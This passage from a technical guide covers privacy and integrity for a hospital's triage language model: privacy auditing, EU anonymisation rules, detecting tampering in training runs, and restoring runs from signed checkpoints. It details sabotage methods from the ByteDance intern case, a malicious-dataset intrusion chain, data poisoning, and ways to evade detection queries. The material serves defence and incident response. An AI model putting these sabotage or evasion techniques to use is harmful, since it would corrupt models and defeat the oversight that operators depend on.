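| Restricted outputs | Information an outsider receives | Tests that need probabilities | Tests that use only answers, and anyone who has the weights |
| Synthetic data | The final model's direct contact with real notes | Tests of the final model on the original notes | Anything the generator copied |
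| Unlearning | Traces of selected notes | Loss tests on those notes | All other notes, and older checkpoints |

Deduplication has the clearest evidence of protecting individual records, which comes from Banaei and colleagues' tests with repeated papers. The hospital should look for repeated paragraphs as well as repeated notes.

Training for fewer passes or stopping early can limit how much the model memorises. In one experiment by Hayes and colleagues, the membership test's AUC on a model with 140 million weights rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. But at very low false positive rates, the test sometimes identified fewer members after later passes, so stopping early may not help the most exposed patients. Hayes and colleagues also found that records seen late in training were generally easier to identify, but putting sensitive notes first isn't a dependable defence. In the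 OLMo 2 study, documents inserted early lost at least 79% of their peak effect by the end of the stage, but they had started with a larger effect, and the timing made little difference to the final model.

The hospital can restrict the model's output to the urgency level with little loss of usefulness, since nurses need nothing else. An attacker can still look for signs that a letter was in the training data by changing it word by word and counting the changes needed to alter the answer, because it often takes more changes when the model was trained on the text.

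The generator that produces synthetic notes is trained on real ones, so it may reproduce a rare case almost exactly. If it was trained with differential privacy, all its output has the same guarantee. Otherwise, the hospital's real notes can still leak through the generator.

Unlearning adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on certain patient notes. Most methods only approximate this, and a note can stand out afterwards if its loss is unusually high. Retraining without the note removes its influence, but someone with both the old and new models can compare them to find out which patient asked for deletion.

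None of these measures restricts how much a single note can change the model, so none can provide a limit like the one in the first table. The only evidence that they work comes from attacks that people have tried.

### When privacy noise costs too much

The best argument for relying on the alternatives to differential privacy is that errors in triage also harm patients. If a differentially private model misses more heart attacks, it harms people to prevent a disclosure that may never happen. The alternatives address causes of leakage that researchers have measured, and deduplication can also improve a model. The most likely outside attacker sees only urgency levels. A guarantee of ε = 8 per note would give little assurance about a patient with ten notes, so the hospital might give up accuracy and still depend on tests.

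The weakness of this argument is that tests often understate how much such defences leak. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* examined five defences that offered no proof of privacy and found that their original tests had understated leakage by a factor of about ten, partly because they overlooked the most exposed records. None of the five did as well as DP-SGD tuned for high accuracy, even though DP-SGD's guarantee at that setting was too weak to rule anything out. If ε = 2 reduces accuracy too much, the hospital should therefore try a little noise before giving up on it.

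### Auditing with planted records

A mistake in the code can void the guarantee. For example, a program that clips the average gradient of a batch instead of each note's gradient may run normally and still report ε = 1. An audit looks for such mistakes by planting records and trying to detect them. The proof gives an upper limit on the leakage, and the audit gives a lower one. If a test of a planted record has known true and false positive rates, the definition implies that

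ε ≥ log((TPR − δ)/FPR).

An auditor would have to train hundreds of models with and without a record to estimate those rates for it. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) avoids this by planting many records in a single run.

1. The auditor writes, say, 1,000 invented notes and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it.
2. The hospital trains one model.
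3. The auditor guesses which notes were included, and may skip those that are hard to judge.
4. The auditor compares the number of correct guesses with the most that the claimed ε would allow.

If δ is negligible, the probability that each guess is right is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% for ε = 1. Suppose the auditor gets 90 of 100 guesses right. If ε were at most 1, as claimed, the chance of doing that well would be less than 1 in 10,000, so the claim is almost certainly false. The auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that ε is at least about 1.6.

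A pass is much weaker evidence. If the auditor gets 60 of 100 guesses right, the result shows only that ε is a little above zero. The true value could still be larger than claimed if a better attack exists or if real notes leak more than the planted ones. Even 100 correct guesses out of 100 would show only that ε is at least 3.5, so this audit could never refute a false claim of ε = 4. Refuting a claim of ε = 8 would take about 9,000 guesses without a mistake.

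The planted records have to match the protected unit. For a guarantee per patient, the auditor should invent whole patients, some with ten notes, and flip one coin for each. Instead of writing its own tools, the hospital can use the free library described in Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy*, which was also used for VaultGemma and has components for clipping, noise, sampling, accounting and auditing.

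### What European regulators expect of an "anonymous" model

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous data, so developers have a strong reason to call their models anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) advised national regulators on how to judge such claims. It said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and asked regulators to decide case by case.

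A model qualifies only if it is very unlikely, for every person in the training data, that anyone could extract their personal data from the model directly or obtain it through queries, even by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including direct access to the weights. An average result over all patients can't show that a model meets this standard, because the model fails if even one patient's data is exposed.

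The EDPB names differential privacy as a relevant training method but sets no value of ε and treats no single measure as decisive. It says restricting outputs can make leaks through queries less likely but may not help against someone with direct access to the model. Tests should cover membership inference, repetition of training text and reconstruction, among other attacks, and passing them is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. An internal model may need less testing than a public one.

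Developers also have to document their reasoning. The opinion's list includes the risk assessment, advice from the data protection officer, the measures taken at each stage, who ran which tests and when, and the ratio of training data to weights. The hospital's notes contain about 100 million tokens, or one for every 80 of the model's 8 billion weights, and that ratio would do little to reassure a regulator. If the regulator can't confirm that the measures worked, it may find that the developer has failed to show compliance.

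#### The 2026 draft guidelines

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), dated 7 July 2026, give more detail. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), they are meant to replace the 2014 guidance on which the earlier opinion relied. The final text may differ, since the public consultation runs until 30 October 2026, according to the law firm Hunton.

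Under the draft, data is anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data about that person, or infer something specific and meaningful about them. If any of these is possible, the developer has to investigate further. The draft counts membership inference as a form of the last, and gives the example of an attacker who works out from a supposedly anonymous dataset that Alex belongs to a rowing club.

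One test for an inference closely resembles the definition of differential privacy. The developer produces the data with and without the person's record and checks whether the inference still works. If it works equally well both times, it comes from general knowledge and doesn't count against the data. The draft sets no numerical limit on the difference, so using a given ε doesn't guarantee that the data will pass.

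The draft also considers whether an attacker can recognise a correct result. A method that correctly infers one employee's salary doesn't count as effective if the attacker can't tell which employee's it is. This supports reporting true positives at a low false positive rate.

The same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. The hospital keeps the original notes, so it should treat the model as personal data, even if an organisation that received only the model might not have to. A theft could also change the assessment by giving the model to people the hospital had assumed would never have access.

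### The hospital's choice

In every version of the model, the hospital should remove repeated passages, use LoRA and return only the urgency level. It should then train a differentially private version with ε = 2 and δ = 10^−7 per patient. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, no test could then identify a patient in that version's training data more than 0.74% of the time, which meets the pass mark.

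Before seeing any results, clinicians should decide how much accuracy the hospital can give up. They might allow one extra missed emergency per 100 urgent letters, with a separate limit for rare conditions. Under that limit, if the held-back notes include 2,000 urgent letters, the private version could miss at most 20 more emergencies than the ordinary one.

If the private version meets the limits, the hospital should use it. If it doesn't, the hospital should try a weaker setting, such as ε = 8 per patient, and describe it as a precaution rather than a proof. If that also misses too many urgent letters, the hospital can use the ordinary version internally, provided that it passes the membership tests, no patient remains badly exposed, and the hospital guards the model's weights as carefully as the notes. The hospital should not give either fallback version to anyone outside the group.

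An auditor can check the private version as follows:

- Ask for the guarantee in one sentence that states ε, δ and the protected unit. If the unit is a note, find the patient with the most notes and calculate the guarantee for that patient.
- Compare the batch size, number of steps and noise level given to the accountant with those in the training log. Any difference invalidates the reported ε.
- Feed the training program an invented patient whose notes produce an enormous gradient, with the noise switched off. The patient's contribution to the sum must be no longer than C.
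- Count the trial runs that used patients' notes and check that the total ε includes them.
- Plant invented patients by coin flip in a separate run of the same program and carry out the single-run audit. A result above the claimed ε is a failure. For a result below it, record how many guesses the auditor made, since that determines how large a leak the audit could have detected.

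## Detecting tampering and restoring a trustworthy training run

An audit of a finished model relies on the training run having followed the approved recipe, but an intruder or a colleague can change that recipe during the run. The hospital therefore needs records that would reveal the change and a way to restore a version of the run it can trust.

### What to record

| Record | What each entry should contain | What an investigator can learn |
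|---|---|---|
| Job submissions | Person or program, source address, time, code version, container image, settings | Who started a job, and exactly what it ran |
| Credential use | Account, address, time, request, and whether the system refused it | Whether someone used an account in an unusual way |
| Artifact access | Every file that anyone read, replaced or deleted in the data store, artifact store and registry | Who copied or changed a model |
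| Hashes | Code, installed libraries, base model, notes and checkpoints | Which file changed, and between which two times |
| Training state | Order of the notes, random seeds, loss, hardware errors | Whether an hour of the run gives the same result when repeated |

These records should go to a separate system where the training team's accounts can add entries but not delete them. The log should also include refused requests. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, the first attempts to reach the cloud metadata service failed, according to the security software company Elastic, so a refused request was one of the earliest available signs of the attack.

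Even a good alert comes too late to stop some attacks. 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes an engineer in Beijing whose department had moved off a computing cluster in 2024 and told its staff they no longer had the right to use it. His old login still worked, and he used it to start deleting another department's files with full administrative rights, then went home. Staff noticed 17 hours later, after the company had lost 89 terabytes of training material and models. Prosecutors concluded that he wanted space to run an outsider's model on the company's machines. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and his appeal failed.

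That deletion averaged about 1.5 gigabytes a second. At the same speed, the hospital's notes would be deleted in under a second and its 16-gigabyte model in about 11 seconds. The hospital needs a backup that no training account can delete.

### Ordinary events that add up to theft

Data scientists routinely list models, read descriptions and download files, so Hawkins wrote detection queries that look for several of these events together. On SageMaker, the queries search for one account performing every action listed in a single row of the table, from one network address, within 24 hours.

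| Suspected attack | Events to look for |
|---|---|
| Model theft | Lists the models, reads a model's description, checks whether the storage keeps old versions, downloads a file |
| Model replacement | The same events, plus an upload |
| Hostile start-up script | Lists the notebooks, creates a start-up script, changes a notebook's settings, stops the notebook and restarts it |

A similar query for Azure ML combines the storage log with the service's own log to find an account that looked up a model and its storage location, downloaded files and uploaded others.

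The queries found the attacks that Hawkins's team staged, but he gives no false alarm rate. An attacker can evade the queries by waiting a day between steps, changing address, or going straight to a file whose location they already know. The hospital's own release process may produce the same events as a replacement attack, but exempting it from the query would also exempt anyone who steals its credentials. It is better to check that each upload to the registry's storage corresponds to an approved release, and to raise an alert for any that doesn't.

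A query also finds nothing if the log omits the relevant events. Amazon's audit log leaves out reads and writes of individual stored files unless the customer turns that recording on. MLflow's tracking server keeps the access log that Hawkins searches only if it is started with extra settings. An auditor should therefore put a dummy model in the registry, copy and replace it from a test account, and time how long a person takes to respond.

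### From a malicious dataset to an alert

Elastic mapped the stages of the Hugging Face intrusion to alerts in its own products. The signs are useful with any monitoring software.

| Stage | Sign to watch for | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| A dataset runs code | The data loader starts a command shell or a download program | Process records on the machine |
| Theft of credentials | A program searches environment variables or opens cloud key files | Process and file records |
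| Use of credentials | An account checks its own permissions, lists secrets, or connects from a new address | Kubernetes and cloud audit logs |
| Takeover of more machines | Someone creates a container with administrative rights or access to the host's disk | Kubernetes audit logs |
| Remote control and data theft | A program encodes data and then contacts an unusual address | Process and network records |

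Elastic advises keeping these alerts on even for trusted programs. Hostile code in a dataset runs inside the hospital's own loader, under the loader's identity, so exempting the loader would also exempt the hostile code. Staff can still silence repeated harmless alerts, such as those from package installations on a build machine.

The intruder's method of reading files did not start a shell, so the first sign in the table would not have revealed it. In a case like that, the hospital's first warning might be the use of a stolen credential.

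Elastic sells detection software and built its mapping from public accounts. It replayed the intrusion with mock data to test how well its tools connect the alerts, and it does not claim complete coverage. The mapping is a good checklist of which logs to collect, but it does not prove that the alerts would have stopped the intruder.

### Why sabotage looks like bad luck

Most of these alerts are designed to detect outsiders, stolen credentials and data leaving the network. Someone with permission to change training code can ruin a run without triggering any of them, and the team may blame the hardware.

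Large runs fail often. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Six involved silent data corruption, in which a chip computes a wrong result without raising an error. A saboteur who stopped such a run once a day would increase the number of failures by only about an eighth.

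Sabotage should be easier to notice on a small cluster. Suppose the hospital's differentially private version takes ten days on 64 GPUs, because it needs many passes through the notes and a separate gradient for each patient. At Meta's rate per GPU, the hospital should expect about 0.3 unexpected interruptions. If interruptions were independent, fewer than 1 in 200 such runs would have three or more by chance. But one faulty GPU can fail repeatedly, and rented machines may be less reliable than Meta's, so three interruptions would justify an investigation but would not be evidence of sabotage.

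Interruptions are visible, but a run that continues and learns badly is harder to explain, because a high learning rate, a bad batch of data or an altered program can each make the loss jump.

### The ByteDance intern case

#### What the company confirmed and what people rumoured

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024. In October it confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with the training jobs of a research project. 凤凰网's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026) describes an internal notice of 5 November 2024. According to the notice, the intern was unhappy with how his team allocated resources, and in June and July he wrote and altered code to attack the jobs.

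Social media posts relayed by Fortune (2024) went much further, claiming that he had in effect planted a virus in the company's training system and caused up to $10 million in damage. ByteDance called reports of more than 8,000 affected GPUs and losses above $10 million seriously exaggerated. It also said that the interference had not affected its official projects, online services or large language models, according to 聯合新聞網's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*.

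#### The court's decision

ByteDance sued Tian in Beijing for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. It also wanted a public apology, according to Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. The court found that Tian had breached his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit his wages, according to Bloomberg's account of the ruling, relayed in 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). It rejected the larger claim and the demand for an apology. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

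Tian accepts the award and describes it as equal to his three years of wages plus some of the company's legal costs. It is unclear whether the 500,000 yuan includes the forfeited wages.

#### Two accounts of what happened

In a podcast released on 12 October 2026, Tian said that another intern had been taking computing resources and stopping other people's programs. Tian had GPT write a program that stopped or froze that intern's jobs and used it about five times over roughly ten days. He admits breaking the rules but denies touching anyone else's experiments.

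Former colleagues published a very different account online the same day, under their own names. 虎嗅网's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), an opinion piece, summarises it. They allege that the sabotage began in March 2024, three months before the period in ByteDance's notice, and continued until the end of July. The first target was an image project called LlamaGen, where they say Tian added noise to the weights of a component that the training job loaded. They say he later moved to Goku, a larger video project, and allege several kinds of tampering:

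- Altered training code moved the weights in the direction that raised the error.
- Other code doubled the size of each step while the log showed the normal value.
- The program shuffled the data by the current time instead of a fixed seed, so nobody could reproduce a fault.
- Very occasionally, one machine skipped its exchange of data with the others, which froze the whole job.
- Altered system files kept their original modification dates.

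The team assumed these problems were the usual faults of large-scale training. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching the jobs. One machine in a hundred would malfunction, and restarting it would fix the problem. The colleagues say Tian attended the daily meetings about the faults, so he would have known what the team planned to check next.

On 30 July, someone noticed that the PyTorch source code on one machine had changed. According to login records, only the machine's owner and Tian had used it. Tian said he had wanted to study the code. The next day, the team found what it believed was sabotage code in his personal folder.

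No court has confirmed this longer account. 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) checked the backgrounds of three signatories, all former ByteDance interns, and found that two were joint first authors of the Goku paper. Those two probably know the project, but that doesn't verify each technical claim. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the new allegations when the article appeared. Both sides agree that he interfered with running jobs, but they disagree about how long it lasted, how many people it affected, and whether he changed what models learned as well as stopping them.

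If the colleagues are right about the dates, a team that relied on the company's dates and restored a checkpoint from the end of May could have brought back up to three months of sabotaged work.

### Telling tampering from a fault

Comparing file hashes would have exposed an altered copy of PyTorch regardless of its modification date. The hospital should hash the installed libraries on all eight machines every hour and compare them with the approved container image. Researchers often have good reasons to modify PyTorch while debugging, so this check should apply only to production runs.

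Investigators can also check the size of each step without trusting the log. With a learning rate of 0.001 and an update of length 3, recomputed on a clean machine, the weights should move by 0.003. If two copies of the weights saved one step apart differ by 0.006, something has doubled the step.

The most general test is to replay part of the run. An engineer loads a saved checkpoint on a separately built machine, processes the same notes in the same order with the same random numbers, and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. Small differences are normal because GPUs may add numbers in a different order, so the hospital should first replay an hour of untampered training several times to learn their usual size. In a differentially private run, the seeds for the noise must stay secret because anyone who has them can subtract the noise.

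Replaying an hour of the run on all 64 GPUs takes 64 GPU-hours, so replaying 20 hours chosen at random takes 1,280, a twelfth of the run's total. If a tenth of the run's 240 hours contain tampering, that sample has about an 88% chance of including at least one tampered hour. But a replay can't reveal poisoned notes, because it trains on the same notes as the original run.

### What a signed checkpoint proves

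A program signs a checkpoint by computing the file's hash and processing that hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file has not changed since it was signed and that the signer had access to the private key.

The signature is more useful if it covers a provenance record as well as the file. For checkpoint k, the record could be

r_k = (H(checkpoint k), H(r_{k−1}), H(code), H(list of notes), settings),

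where H is the hash function. Each record contains the hash of the one before it, so an intruder can't replace a checkpoint in the middle of the series without breaking every later link. Including the hash of the code lets an investigator find every checkpoint that came from a bad version.

Such a record could also settle disputes over where a model came from. Tian's former colleagues allege that he gave them PixArt, an open-source model, to test and presented it as his project's own. They have published no technical evidence. With signed records, anyone on the team could have checked whether the model came from the project's training run.

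A checkpoint's signature can't be trusted if the training job holds the private key, because an intruder who controls the job can sign a sabotaged checkpoint. The hospital should keep the key in a separate service that takes its own measurement of the code. Hardware attestation can strengthen that measurement.

Even a perfect signature can't show that the data were clean. Suppose a contractor adds 90 false notes on Monday and the hospital signs the list of notes on Tuesday. Every later check will pass, because the hospital signed the false notes along with the rest. The record becomes useful once someone identifies a false note, because it shows which models were trained on that note.

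### The response, in order

1. Contain the attack. Stop the run, block new releases from the registry, and disconnect the affected machines from the network. Leave them switched on, because their memory may contain keys or programs that exist nowhere else. Meanwhile, the hospitals should use the last model approved before the suspect period, or let nurses sort the letters themselves.
2. Preserve the evidence. Copy the memory, disks, logs and checkpoints to storage that the training team can't change, and record the hash of each copy. A few people from outside the team should lead the investigation and keep its progress private, in case the person responsible is attending the team's meetings.
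3. Revoke credentials. This includes every credential the affected machines could read, even if nobody appears to have used it. If a stolen key works from elsewhere, staff should revoke it at once, without waiting for the copies in step 2.
4. Date the earliest tampering. The last matching hash and the first wrong one give a range of times. Login records may push the start earlier. File modification dates and a suspect's own account are not enough to move it later.
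5. Choose a checkpoint. Take the last one from before the start of that range, and verify its signature and its links to earlier records.
6. Verify the inputs. Compare the notes, base model, packages and loader with hashes from before the tampering, and look separately for poisoned notes.
7. Retrain on machines rebuilt from clean images. Reinstalling only the file that someone found could leave another altered one in place.
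8. Retest the new model as if it were the first. It has to pass the accuracy, evasion and membership tests again, along with backdoor tests, which can miss a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows.

Retraining also affects the privacy guarantee. If the intruder copied checkpoints from the discarded part of the run, the updates in that part also reveal something about patients. For a run with ε = 2, adding five days to the planned ten would raise ε to about 2.4 against that intruder, which is slightly too weak to guarantee the hospital's pass mark. If the intruder had switched off the clipping or the noise, the discarded updates would have no privacy guarantee.

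### What going back costs

Suppose the hospital discovers the tampering at the end of the ten-day run, and the evidence shows that it began between days 5 and 7. The day-5 checkpoint is the latest one that certainly predates the tampering. Returning to it discards five days on 64 GPUs, or 5 × 24 × 64 = 7,680 GPU-hours. The table uses a rental price of $3 to $4 per GPU-hour.

| What the evidence shows | Return to | GPU-hours discarded | Cost of repeating them |
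|---|---|---|---|
| Code tampering began on day 7 | Day 7 | 4,608 | $14,000 to $18,000 |
| Code tampering began between days 5 and 7 | Day 5 | 7,680 | $23,000 to $31,000 |
| Someone poisoned the notes before the run | The original base model | 15,360 | $46,000 to $61,000 |

Narrowing the range could save up to 3,072 GPU-hours. If the tampering affected every step once it began, the hospital can replay an hour from the middle of the two days, check whether it matches, and then halve the remaining range. Six replays, using 384 GPU-hours in total, would find the hour it started. This requires hourly checkpoints, which take little storage for the hospital because LoRA keeps them small.

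Halving doesn't work if the tampering was occasional, because a clean hour may follow a corrupted one. The hospital would have to replay all 48 hours, which takes as much compute as training those two days again, so it should return to day 5.

If someone poisoned the notes before the run, the day-5 checkpoint is unsafe too, because the model had been learning from them since the first day. The hospital then has to find and remove the false notes before restarting, or it will use another 15,360 GPU-hours training the same backdoor into the new model.
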